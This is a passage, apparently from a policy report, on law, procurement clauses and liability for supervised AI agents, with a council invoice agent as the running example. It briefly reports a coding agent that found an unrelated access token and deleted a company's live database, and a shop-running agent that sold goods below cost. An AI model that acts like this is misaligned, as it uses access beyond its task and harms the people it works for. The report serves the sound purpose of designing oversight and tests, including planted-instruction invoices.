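California's conditions resemble two of the four that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective reviewer, namely knowledge and the power to change the result. The text has no separate condition for the other two, attention and motive. An employer could hire qualified reviewers, give them full authority and then set a pace that makes analysis impossible. California's second condition should rule this out, but only if somebody checks how long the reviews take.

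The consequences also differ. In the EU, a solely automated decision of this kind is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, it is generally lawful if the organisation tells the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result, although stricter limits apply to sensitive data. In California, a business must give notice and usually offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The same automated refusal could therefore be unlawful in one of these places and lawful in the other two.

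### Decisions reserved for clinicians

Lawmakers can also specify who must decide. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

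The ban on delay prohibits an insurer's agent from wearing patients down with requests for documents. The law also applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its process is not an algorithm, as Cigna has argued in court about PxDx.

The denials that ProPublica reported date from 2022, before SB 1120 existed. A doctor who signed a denial in 1.2 seconds today would meet the licence requirement but not the law's other requirements. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator would have to prove the failure from records of what the doctor opened and for how long.

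The wording is less clear on whether software may approve claims alone. The ban covers only denying, delaying and modifying care, which suggests that automatic approvals are lawful. But the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and an approval could be one. Allowing automatic approvals fits the law's purpose better, since an approval doesn't deprive the patient of care.

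### Thousands of small actions

These rules suit identifiable decisions, such as a loan, a dismissal or an operation, where someone can ask who made the decision. An agent's work is harder to divide into separate decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop for a month. The agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them, and the shop lost money. A reviewer who saw each discount separately might have approved them all.

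Harm to a person can build up in the same way. Suppose the agent rates suppliers, takes a point from the painter whenever an invoice is late or unclear, and stops inviting quotes from anyone rated below 40. No single deduction affects him significantly, but after a year his rating has fallen below 40 and he gets no more work from the council, although nobody decided to bar him.

Article 22 can cover this result because it applies based on the effect on the person and does not require a formal decision letter. The SCHUFA ruling also suggests looking back to the step that settled the outcome, which here is the rating. An officer who reviews only the final step sees the number 38 and cannot practically judge the dozens of deductions behind it. For the review to count, the officer would need the invoices and the reason for each deduction. The painter would also have to find out what happened,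 and a person who never receives a refusal has little reason to ask for a review.

The threshold of significance makes human review practical. If the agent handles 3,000 invoices a month and proposes action against 15 sole traders, an officer who spends 20 minutes on each proposal needs five hours. Reviewing every invoice that carefully would take 1,000 hours. But the council then depends on software to identify those 15 cases, so the supplier register must record who is a sole trader, and the rules must catch informal exclusions as well as formal ones.

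Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's drafters had in mind systems with a settled purpose and a stable level of risk, whereas agents adapt and work across many settings. The Act requires public bodies to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them, but that assessment may be out of date once an agent's behaviour changes. Even ordinary systems are hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%.

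They also doubt that Article 14's controls will work for agents. They write that people may be unable to follow an agent's actions in real time, and that an automatic kill switch works only if someone foresaw the events that should trigger it. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist. Close oversight could also remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

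Some of this is overstated for a council's invoice agent, because an officer can press a stop button or cancel the agent's bank login even for a reason nobody foresaw. The objection about undoing actions is stronger. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "reverse" an output, and no design can guarantee that once money is in a fraudster's account. For such actions, holding the payment before it is sent may be the only oversight that works, even though the Act does not explicitly require it.

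Data protection authorities have started to address agents. In July 2026 the French authority, the CNIL, and the country's AI and Digital Council published a note on where autonomous systems that handle personal data might strain the GDPR. The note explores some legal and technical remedies but neither sets out definitive expectations nor announces guidance, according to *Agentic AI* on Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The British and Spanish authorities had issued statements earlier in the year, both holding that an organisation remains responsible for what its agents do with personal data. The council using the agent therefore cannot wait for an authority to tell it which of the agent's steps amount to a decision, and should write down its own answer and reasons.

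### Paying an invoice and barring a painter

The agent's €4,800 payment to the heating contractor probably triggers none of these laws. Invoice payment is not among the AI Act's listed uses. Article 22 protects only individuals, so it doesn't cover a contractor that is a company, and a sole trader isn't harmed by receiving money the council owes. Article 22 might apply if the agent withheld the money for two months, since a sole trader could then miss a rent payment. The council's financial rules may require a signature, but these laws allow it to use an automated reviewer for ordinary payments.

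However, under the draft guidelines, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The vendor of a general office agent could therefore have to comply with Article 14 even though this customer uses the product only to pay bills.

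Barring the painter is far more likely to be covered. The listed area of employment includes access to self-employment and decisions to end work-related contracts. The draft guidelines extend that area to freelancers, service providers and self-employed people, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. A sole trader who paints the council's offices fits that description better than one who sells the council paint, because the seller supplies goods rather than work.

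The council may become the provider. According to Data Protection Report, one way a user of AI takes on a provider's obligations is by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose. If the council sets up a general agent to rate sole traders and drop the worst, it could have to meet Article 14's design duties itself. Under the omnibus, the original vendor must then help with documents, known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out adapting the product for high-risk use.

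Article 22 already applies to the painter. Losing a main customer can affect him as much as losing a job, so the council needs either real human involvement or an exception. Two of the exceptions look weak here. It is hard to call automation necessary for the contract when an officer could decide instead, and consent means little from someone who needs the work. The remaining exception applies only if a national law authorises the automated decision.

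A second model that checks the first does not help with "solely", because two automated steps are still automated processing. What an automated reviewer may do under each law is as follows:

| Law | Paying an invoice | Barring a sole trader |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Allowed; the use is not on the list, subject to the question about general-purpose agents | It can assist, but people must hold the oversight role |
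| GDPR, Article 22 | Allowed for ordinary payments | Not enough, unless an exception applies |
| UK Act of 2025 | Allowed | Does not count as human involvement, but may decide if the council provides the safeguards and uses no sensitive data |
| California's privacy rules | Do not cover public bodies; a private company could use one | Do not cover public bodies; a private company would have to give notice and usually an opt-out or a human appeal |
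| California's SB 1120 | Not relevant | Not relevant; for an insurer, software cannot replace the clinician in a denial |

In the EU, the council could let the agent collect the painter's invoices and use an automated reviewer to check the file for errors. An officer would then hear the painter's explanation and decide, with time to disagree and a written record of the reasons. If the automated reviewer finds that the suspicion came from a misread invoice, it can close the case without an officer, because the painter keeps his work.

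## What do government buying rules and contracts require?

The council is probably free to let its agent pay the heating contractor €4,800 without anyone's approval. If it wants an officer to approve such payments anyway, it can require that in its contract with the vendor and refuse to pay for an agent that doesn't comply.

If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, some controls can only come from the vendor. The council can tell its officers to read every payment request, but only the vendor can make the software hold a payment, show the officer the real inputs and record what was on the screen. The council has the most influence before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. Even then, a large vendor may refuse to change its standard terms for one small customer. Shared clauses help because many public buyers can ask for the same terms.

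### Two White House memoranda

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the main US federal rules in April 2025. Memorandum M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Neither applies to national security systems.

M-25-21 reserves its strictest duties for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Refusing someone a benefit would normally count, while paying a contractor's invoice would not. Agencies had a year to adopt a set of minimum practices for such systems. Three of them concern human control:

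- Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suitable for the use.
- Where practicable, the system must have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
- Where appropriate, people whom a decision harms must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

None of these requires a person to approve an action in advance, so an agency could comply through supervised autonomy. An appeal comes after the decision, and only if the applicant asks for one. If applicants appealed as rarely as Cigna expected its patients to, 95% of wrong refusals would stand.

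The memorandum also sets no maximum workload for reviewers. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

M-25-22 applies these duties to contracts. Agencies must tell bidders if they might put a product to high-impact use, and must secure terms that let them monitor its performance after purchase. They must also guard against becoming dependent on one vendor, which matters for oversight because an agency that can't manage without a product will hesitate to switch it off.

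OMB issued further guidance in December 2025, after a presidential order against ideological bias in government AI. The guidance added transparency and disclosure duties for contractors, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It did not replace M-25-21, which draft federal contract terms still cited in June 2026.

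### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which much of the US government buys goods and services. In March 2026, it released *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the first draft of a standard AI clause numbered 552.239-7001. Paragraph (e)(3) required contractors to give the government a means to implement "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". Agents also had to summarise the steps between their input and output, including at least their decision points, which model handled the request and why, and how they retrieved information, with links to the sources.

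This would have given buyers a useful record, but a vendor could probably have complied with an activity log and an off-switch. The paragraph did not require an agent to wait for approval. A log of the actual tool calls would have been better evidence than an agent's own summary.

On 17 June GSA published a revised draft for comment in the Federal Register notice *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The new draft focused on protecting government data. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the key changes that GSA highlighted, and human oversight is not among them. The closest successor to paragraph (e)(3) seems to be "Transparency and Auditability", an item in a list of documents and disclosures that contractors would have to supply when the government asked. If so, GSA replaced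 a required software feature with a requirement to provide documentation about it.

The final version of the clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers purchases of agentic systems as well as chatbots, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its usual regulation, so it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, but had not set dates when it issued the clause.

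| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | The contractor provides a means of oversight, and the agent summarises its steps | Documents and disclosures on request | No such duty in Will's account |
| Stopping use | The government may suspend use until the contractor fixes performance problems | The same | The government may suspend use at any time |
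| A change that weakens safeguards or performance | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |
| Breaches of the clause | No general duty to report them | Report any known breach within 72 hours | Report material breaches within 72 hours |

Buyers gain from the right to suspend use at any time, because they no longer have to show a performance problem first. The right lets the government stop using a product, but doesn't guarantee that an official can stop a single payment. Seven days' notice is also slow for an agent like the council's, which makes about 700 payments in a week. Under the June draft, the seven days began only when the contractor identified the change.

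A federal buyer who wants an officer to approve certain actions should therefore write that requirement into the order rather than rely on GSA's clause.

### What contractors objected to

The June draft drew more than 75 comments. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, argued that GSA had written many duties for companies that own and run a model. Most contractors build on another company's model, so they cannot make the developer disclose the model's intermediate steps and may learn of changes only from release notes. The coalition wanted GSA to limit contractors' duties to what they control, or to negotiate terms itself with the leading AI companies and publish a list of approved ones.

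The objection is fair about the inside of a model, but it doesn't excuse a contractor from providing an approval gate, because the program around the model holds or releases each tool call, and the contractor often builds that program. A buyer can ask the contractor for the gate, the log and the stop control, and ask the model's developer for notice of changes.

The coalition also identified a conflict between privacy and review. The June draft required contractors to keep their staff from seeing government data during normal operations, and it counted the model's output as government data. This might have kept the contractor's own experts from checking the output before delivering it. The coalition asked whether GSA meant to prohibit human review for safety or accuracy, even when the government had ordered it. The council could create the same problem if it barred the vendor from seeing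 council invoices but expected it to investigate the agent's mistakes. The council would do better to let named vendor staff open a file for a stated reason, and to log each time they do.

Other complaints were less about oversight. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to rules on unbiased output, among other things, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Another contractors' association, PSC (2026), wanted the requirements phased in and warned that compliance costs could burden small businesses most.

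GSA conceded several points. The final clause applies only when the government is buying AI, and generally not when a contractor uses AI internally. Contractors must now make their "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

### European clauses and British guidance

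The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI address oversight more directly. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. They have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. Public bodies can choose whether to use them.

The full version turns the oversight duties in Article 14 of the AI Act into promises to the buyer. The supplier must build in suitable oversight measures before delivery, and the parties can describe the agreed measures in an annex.

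A council can use these clauses before the Act's own duties apply, and for an invoice agent that the Act may never treat as high-risk. But the clauses use the Act's vague standard of effective oversight. If the parties copy that general wording into the annex, the council will have a right to effective oversight but no easy way to test whether the supplier has provided it. The clauses also leave payment, acceptance of the product and liability to the rest of the contract, so the council has to add terms that let it reject an agent that fails its tests.

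The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025) is guidance for officials and does not bind suppliers. One of its ten principles calls for meaningful human control "at the right stages". The playbook recommends full testing before launch and regular checks afterwards for chatbots that must answer too quickly for a person to review each reply. This is more realistic than requiring a person to review everything, but it is less suitable for irreversible actions such as payments.

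The American, European and British documents all call for some form of human control, but none sets a maximum number of requests per reviewer or a minimum detection rate. Buyers have to supply those figures themselves.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 a vendor, rather than the buyer, insisted on limits related to human control. Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the US Department of Defense, wanted assurances that the department would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. When the two sides could not agree, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant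 for suppliers that could endanger national security.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. He also argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which existing surveillance law had not anticipated. Anthropic accepted that the department, not a private firm, makes military decisions.

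The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use. It said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that a supplier should not be able to restrict lawful military operations. In court, the government added that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

Even if the Pentagon had no interest in either use, the limits could have caused it problems, because someone would have had to interpret them. Whether a weapon is supervised or fully autonomous can depend on whether an operator has time to intervene, and the department did not want to argue about that with a supplier during an operation. Anthropic also had a reason to want more than the existing rules. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the department can rewrite it without Anthropic's consent, whereas changing a contract requires both parties to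 agree.

Courts have split over the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The firm reports that the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models.

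GSA's March draft, published soon after the dispute began, took a position similar to the Pentagon's. It gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. By June, GSA had limited the licence to the work in the contract and removed the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

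Such a ban could have weakened oversight. A vendor's policies may forbid an agent to pay an unknown account without approval or to send passwords to an outside service, and a buyer who forbids all refusals might lose those protections. But a vendor that can change its policies at any time could stop the council's payments overnight. The council can avoid both problems by listing the agreed refusals in the contract and requiring the vendor to get its consent before adding any, except in an emergency.

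### Turning "a human shall remain in the loop" into a specification

Suppose the vendor's draft contract for the council's agent contains only the sentence "a human shall remain in the loop". The vendor could argue that it complies if an officer approves a plan every Monday that reads "pay all matched invoices". To rule that out, the council could replace the sentence with seven terms, each with its own test:

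| Term | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent waits for an officer before it pays more than €750, changes a supplier's bank details, pays an account that changed in the last 30 days, or sends a message outside the fixed templates | Leave one request of each kind unanswered for two days, and check that nothing happens |
| Screen | The officer sees the actual inputs, the order total, the account number in the supplier register and the date it last changed | Submit an invoice that contains a planted instruction, and check that the screen shows any mismatch |
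| Load | Each officer gets at most 50 requests a day, and the rest wait | Send one officer 60 requests, and check that ten wait |
| Detection rate | Officers stop at least 70 of 100 planted false invoices | Run the trial before accepting the product, then plant ten a month |
| Stop time | No new payment starts more than four seconds after an officer presses "stop" | Press it at 20 random moments during a busy trial run |
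| Logs | The vendor keeps the inputs, the screen, the decision, the officer's name, the time and the model version for two years | Pick 20 payments, and reconstruct each within a working day |
| Model change | The vendor gives 30 days' notice and access to the new model, and officers approve every payment until it passes | Rerun old invoices with known answers |

Some actions should be blocked outright rather than sent for approval. The bank account should reject any payment above €5,000, and no officer should be able to use the approval screen to let the agent change its own permissions. The council should also try each controlled action by another route, such as a shell command or the bank's website.

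The €750 threshold comes from the earlier worked example, which assumes that an officer stops 80% of wrong payments. If an officer stopped only 70%, review would be justified only for payments above about €860. The council should revisit the threshold once it has measured what share of wrong payments its officers stop.

If 900 of the 3,000 monthly payments exceed €750, an officer who works 21 days a month gets about 43 requests a day from these payments, which leaves room for seven others. But if 120 requests arrive on the last day of the month, one officer will need three days to clear them. The council can train a second officer or accept that some suppliers will be paid late. The contract must not let the software release payments to shorten the queue.

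A test with 100 false invoices and a pass mark of 70 separates good reviewers from mediocre ones fairly well. An officer with a true detection rate of 80% would pass more than 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 60% would pass only about one time in 40. With 20 false invoices and a pass mark of 14, the weaker officer would pass a quarter of the time.

The full trial is affordable. Reviewing 100 false invoices mixed with 900 genuine ones takes 20 officer-days at the maximum load and costs about €2,000 in staff time. However, officers will probably do better in the trial, where one invoice in ten is false, than afterwards, so the monthly planted invoices are still necessary.

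The vendor can reasonably object that it doesn't employ the officers, so the contract can base responsibility on a review of each missed mismatch. If the screen didn't show the mismatch, the vendor fixes the screen at its own expense. If the screen did show it and the officer approved the payment anyway, the council has to improve the training, the workload or the choice of reviewer. A clearer layout might still help, so both sides should look at mismatches that several officers missed.

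**The stop time.** The council can derive this figure from the loss it is willing to accept:

largest loss after a stop = payments per second × stop time × largest unapproved payment

If the agent makes a payment every two seconds during its nightly run and takes four seconds to stop, two more payments go out, worth at most €1,500 in total. The formula covers only the time after an officer presses the button, so a problem that nobody notices for an hour could cost far more. The council therefore also needs a cap on the night's total. Twenty successful stops are weak evidence that the button is reliable, since they rule out only a failure rate above about 14%. The council should still be able to cancel the agent's bank login as a backup.

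GSA's March draft required contractors to preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. That doesn't help if the vendor deletes its logs after a month and the council discovers a fraud after two months. A payment made in January may be more than 15 months old when auditors examine that year's accounts the following spring. Keeping logs for two years covers that delay and leaves time to investigate.

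**Model changes.** The same draft required contractors to make reasonable efforts to give the government at least 30 days' access to a new major version, or 15 days' access to a minor one, before withdrawing the old model. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that GSA's final clause combines notice of changes with access to the successor and the buyer's own tests. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. With notice alone, the council would know when its old model will be withdrawn, but not whether the new one can recognise a duplicate invoice.

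A vendor may also change its product without announcing it, or the model's developer may change the model without the vendor knowing. The council could rerun the same 300 old invoices every month and compare the results. If the agent makes new mistakes, officers go back to approving every payment until the vendor finds the cause. At 50 requests a day, that would take three officers, so the council should agree in advance which payments can wait.

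The contract also has to specify what happens when the vendor fails a test. The council could withhold a fifth of the monthly fee until the vendor passes, and end the contract after three failures in a year. The vendor may ask for a higher price in return. If the council has to give something up, it could accept shorter log retention or a slower stop time with a lower payment cap. It should keep the approval gate, because its officers can't hold a payment without one.

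## Who answers for harm done by a supervised agent?

The council's contract can specify whether the council or the vendor pays to fix a misleading approval screen, but it can't settle the claim of a supplier whose money went to a fraudster, because the supplier never signed it. Outsiders' claims depend on the general law. The natural starting point is agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others.

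### A principal without a legal agent

A principal answers for what its agent does within the agent's authority. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a law firm's guide, distinguishes actual authority, which the principal grants expressly or by implication, from apparent authority, which exists when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Suppose the council puts an officer in charge of boiler repairs but privately forbids deals above €5,000. A contractor who doesn't know about the limit can usually hold the council to a €6,000 deal.

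A human agent can also be personally liable, for example for fraud, but an AI agent cannot because it is not a legal person. It also doesn't meet the usual definition of an agent. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, requires an agent to consent to the role. The firm expects courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed the system is responsible.

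US law treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of acting "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can form a contract without any person knowing about it. If the council were in one of those states, a boiler order that its agent placed unsupervised could bind it, and an officer's prior approval of the order would also bind it. Human review therefore makes little difference to whether the council owes the money.

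The idea is older than the Act. In 1972 a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a law firm's commentary on a more recent case. The court reasoned that a computer only follows its programmers' directions. This reasoning fits modern AI models poorly, because nobody wrote an instruction to make a particular mistake. A better reason to hold the insurer responsible is that it chose to use the computer and benefited from it, which applies equally to those who use AI agents.

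### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused the refund.

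In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

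The decision does not make companies liable for every mistake their software makes. Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. McCarthy Tétrault suggests that the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot, and expects later cases to focus on such evidence. A council that kept its test results would be better able to defend itself.

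Air Canada also pointed out that the correct information was on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. In June 2026, a German court similarly held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

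In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 introduced this rule, which has been in force since January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis prepared for lawmakers, said that no court had yet tested this defence and warned that state and local agencies that use AI could face more claims.

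TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability, meaning liability without fault. The final text resolves most of that objection because defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly or wholly to blame.

A company that cannot blame the AI for the harm may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, which may bring back part of the banned defence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) notes that AI systems can behave in ways their developers and users cannot foresee. Courts will have to decide whether the company must have been able to foresee the specific error or only that kind of error. For example, anyone could predict that some invoice will fool the council's agent, though not which one.

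An agent can also cause harm when nobody has been careless. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk from agents. If the council tested its agent thoroughly and capped its payments, but the agent still harmed a supplier, negligence law might leave the supplier with the loss. Strict liability would put the loss on the council, which chose to take the risk. AB 316 doesn't impose strict liability. Some US senators from both parties want new civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI that others misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

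Even if an AI agent can't be held responsible for harm, the companies involved can still dispute which of them is. In April 2026 a coding agent made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it. Brinsa argues that calling an agent "rogue" does not explain how it got the power to do harm. Those who might answer for the deletion include the company that left the token in the file, the cloud provider that accepted it, and the makers of the agent and the model.

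AB 316 also allows a vendor to blame a person. If a supplier sued the vendor of the council's agent, the vendor could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could present evidence that an officer had approved the payment.

### Amazon against a shopping agent

On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit issued the first US appeals ruling on AI agents under federal hacking law. It held that an agent is a "tool, not a person" under that law, according to the business training company Enterprise DNA (2026). The ruling lifted a March order that had temporarily barred Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, from Amazon's site. The lower court had found that a user's permission did not override Amazon's express ban, according to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*.

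Vaughn, in *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*, takes this to mean that users, not developers, are liable for what agents do. That reads too much into a ruling on one statute. The case has gone back to the lower court, and the ruling binds only federal district courts in the Ninth Circuit, as the commentator Alex Goryachev points out. The ruling fits the general pattern of treating agents as tools, but it doesn't decide who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

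Vendors may be liable too. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells recruitment software, on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. The court has not yet found that anyone discriminated.

### The moral crumple zone

In all these cases the claim was against a company. When the question is whom to punish, the person supervising the system can fare worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is wrongly held responsible for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

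One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Much of the public blame fell on them. Elish does not deny that they made mistakes, but asks why a system that did most of the flying returned control to them at the worst moment.

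The idea is easy to overuse, because almost anyone who makes a mistake with a machine can claim that it applies to them. Applying it requires showing that the person had little control and that they took more than their share of the blame. The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test case.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car and was supposed to take over if something went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the factory-fitted emergency braking when the car drove itself, and its own software delayed emergency braking by a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The company had cut the crew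 of its test cars from two people to one.

Vasquez was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her less hard. It gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

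The comparison is weaker on control, because Vasquez had a brake and a steering wheel and probably had time to use them. Hardly anyone can watch a machine closely for hours when it rarely fails, but looking at a phone is more of a choice than letting one's mind wander. The comparison is much stronger on blame, because Uber made several decisions that left one person's attention as the last protection, and only that person faced prosecution.

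### Why the operator may still be responsible

An operator accepts the job of preventing harm and may be the only person able to do so at the time. If operators never had to answer for ignoring the road, they would have less reason to watch it. One party's fault also doesn't lessen another's. Vasquez is responsible for looking at her phone, and Uber is responsible for having no better protection against that.

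This argument supports holding people responsible for what they could reasonably have done differently. That includes a driver who watches a phone or a clerk who shares a password, but not a clerk who reads carefully all day and misses one forged invoice at the end. Employers can also misuse the argument, because disciplining a clerk is cheaper than hiring a second one.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

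Green (2021) makes a broader argument about rules that let governments use algorithms as long as a person oversees them. In outline, it runs:

1. These rules rely on overseers to catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence shows that people mostly cannot do this.
3. The rules therefore do not provide the protection they promise.
4. The promise still makes flawed algorithms look safe enough to use.
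5. When one causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

Green concludes that such rules can be harmful as well as ineffective. One of his examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit in 2020. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched Robert Williams to a shoplifter, and the police chief later blamed sloppy investigative work. The detectives had been careless, but blaming them drew attention away from the department's decision to rely on the software.

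The argument depends most on the second step, which is true only to a degree. Reviewers do very badly at some tasks and moderately well at others, so a rule that fails for 300 payments a day might work for ten a day. The fourth step is hard to prove because nobody knows how many agencies would have bought the same software without a promise of oversight. The fifth does not depend on how often overseers fail, since a single failure gives an agency someone to blame.

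Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

At present, a resident who distrusts the council's agent has to show that officers are missing errors. Under Green's proposal, the finance director would have to show beforehand that officers catch enough of them, perhaps through a trial with planted invoices, and elected councillors would vote on it in public. This process would be slow, and councillors, like officers, can approve things without reading them. It seems excessive for an agent that matches invoices, but reasonable for one that decides who gets housing support.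 The council would also need new evidence whenever the vendor changed the model.

### What a person can still add

Involving a person has benefits beyond catching errors. A resident refused housing support may find it degrading to have nobody to appeal to. Staff also have information that the software lacks. A housing officer may know that a family's address is out of date because their building burned down. Green himself discusses the value of discretion, which lets officials adapt a general rule to an unusual case.

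Human reviewers also catch some errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Green cites a study of a child welfare hotline where a software fault had produced wrong risk scores. The staff had other information about the families, which allowed them to override many of those scores. Software that checked only the scores would have lacked that information.

These replies weaken Green's second step but are compatible with his remedy, since an agency that values appeals can be asked to show that people use them and sometimes win. The replies also support review that uses judgment and local knowledge, such as talking to a resident, much more than they support clicking "approve" on the hundredth payment of the day, which uses neither.

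### Singapore's division of duties

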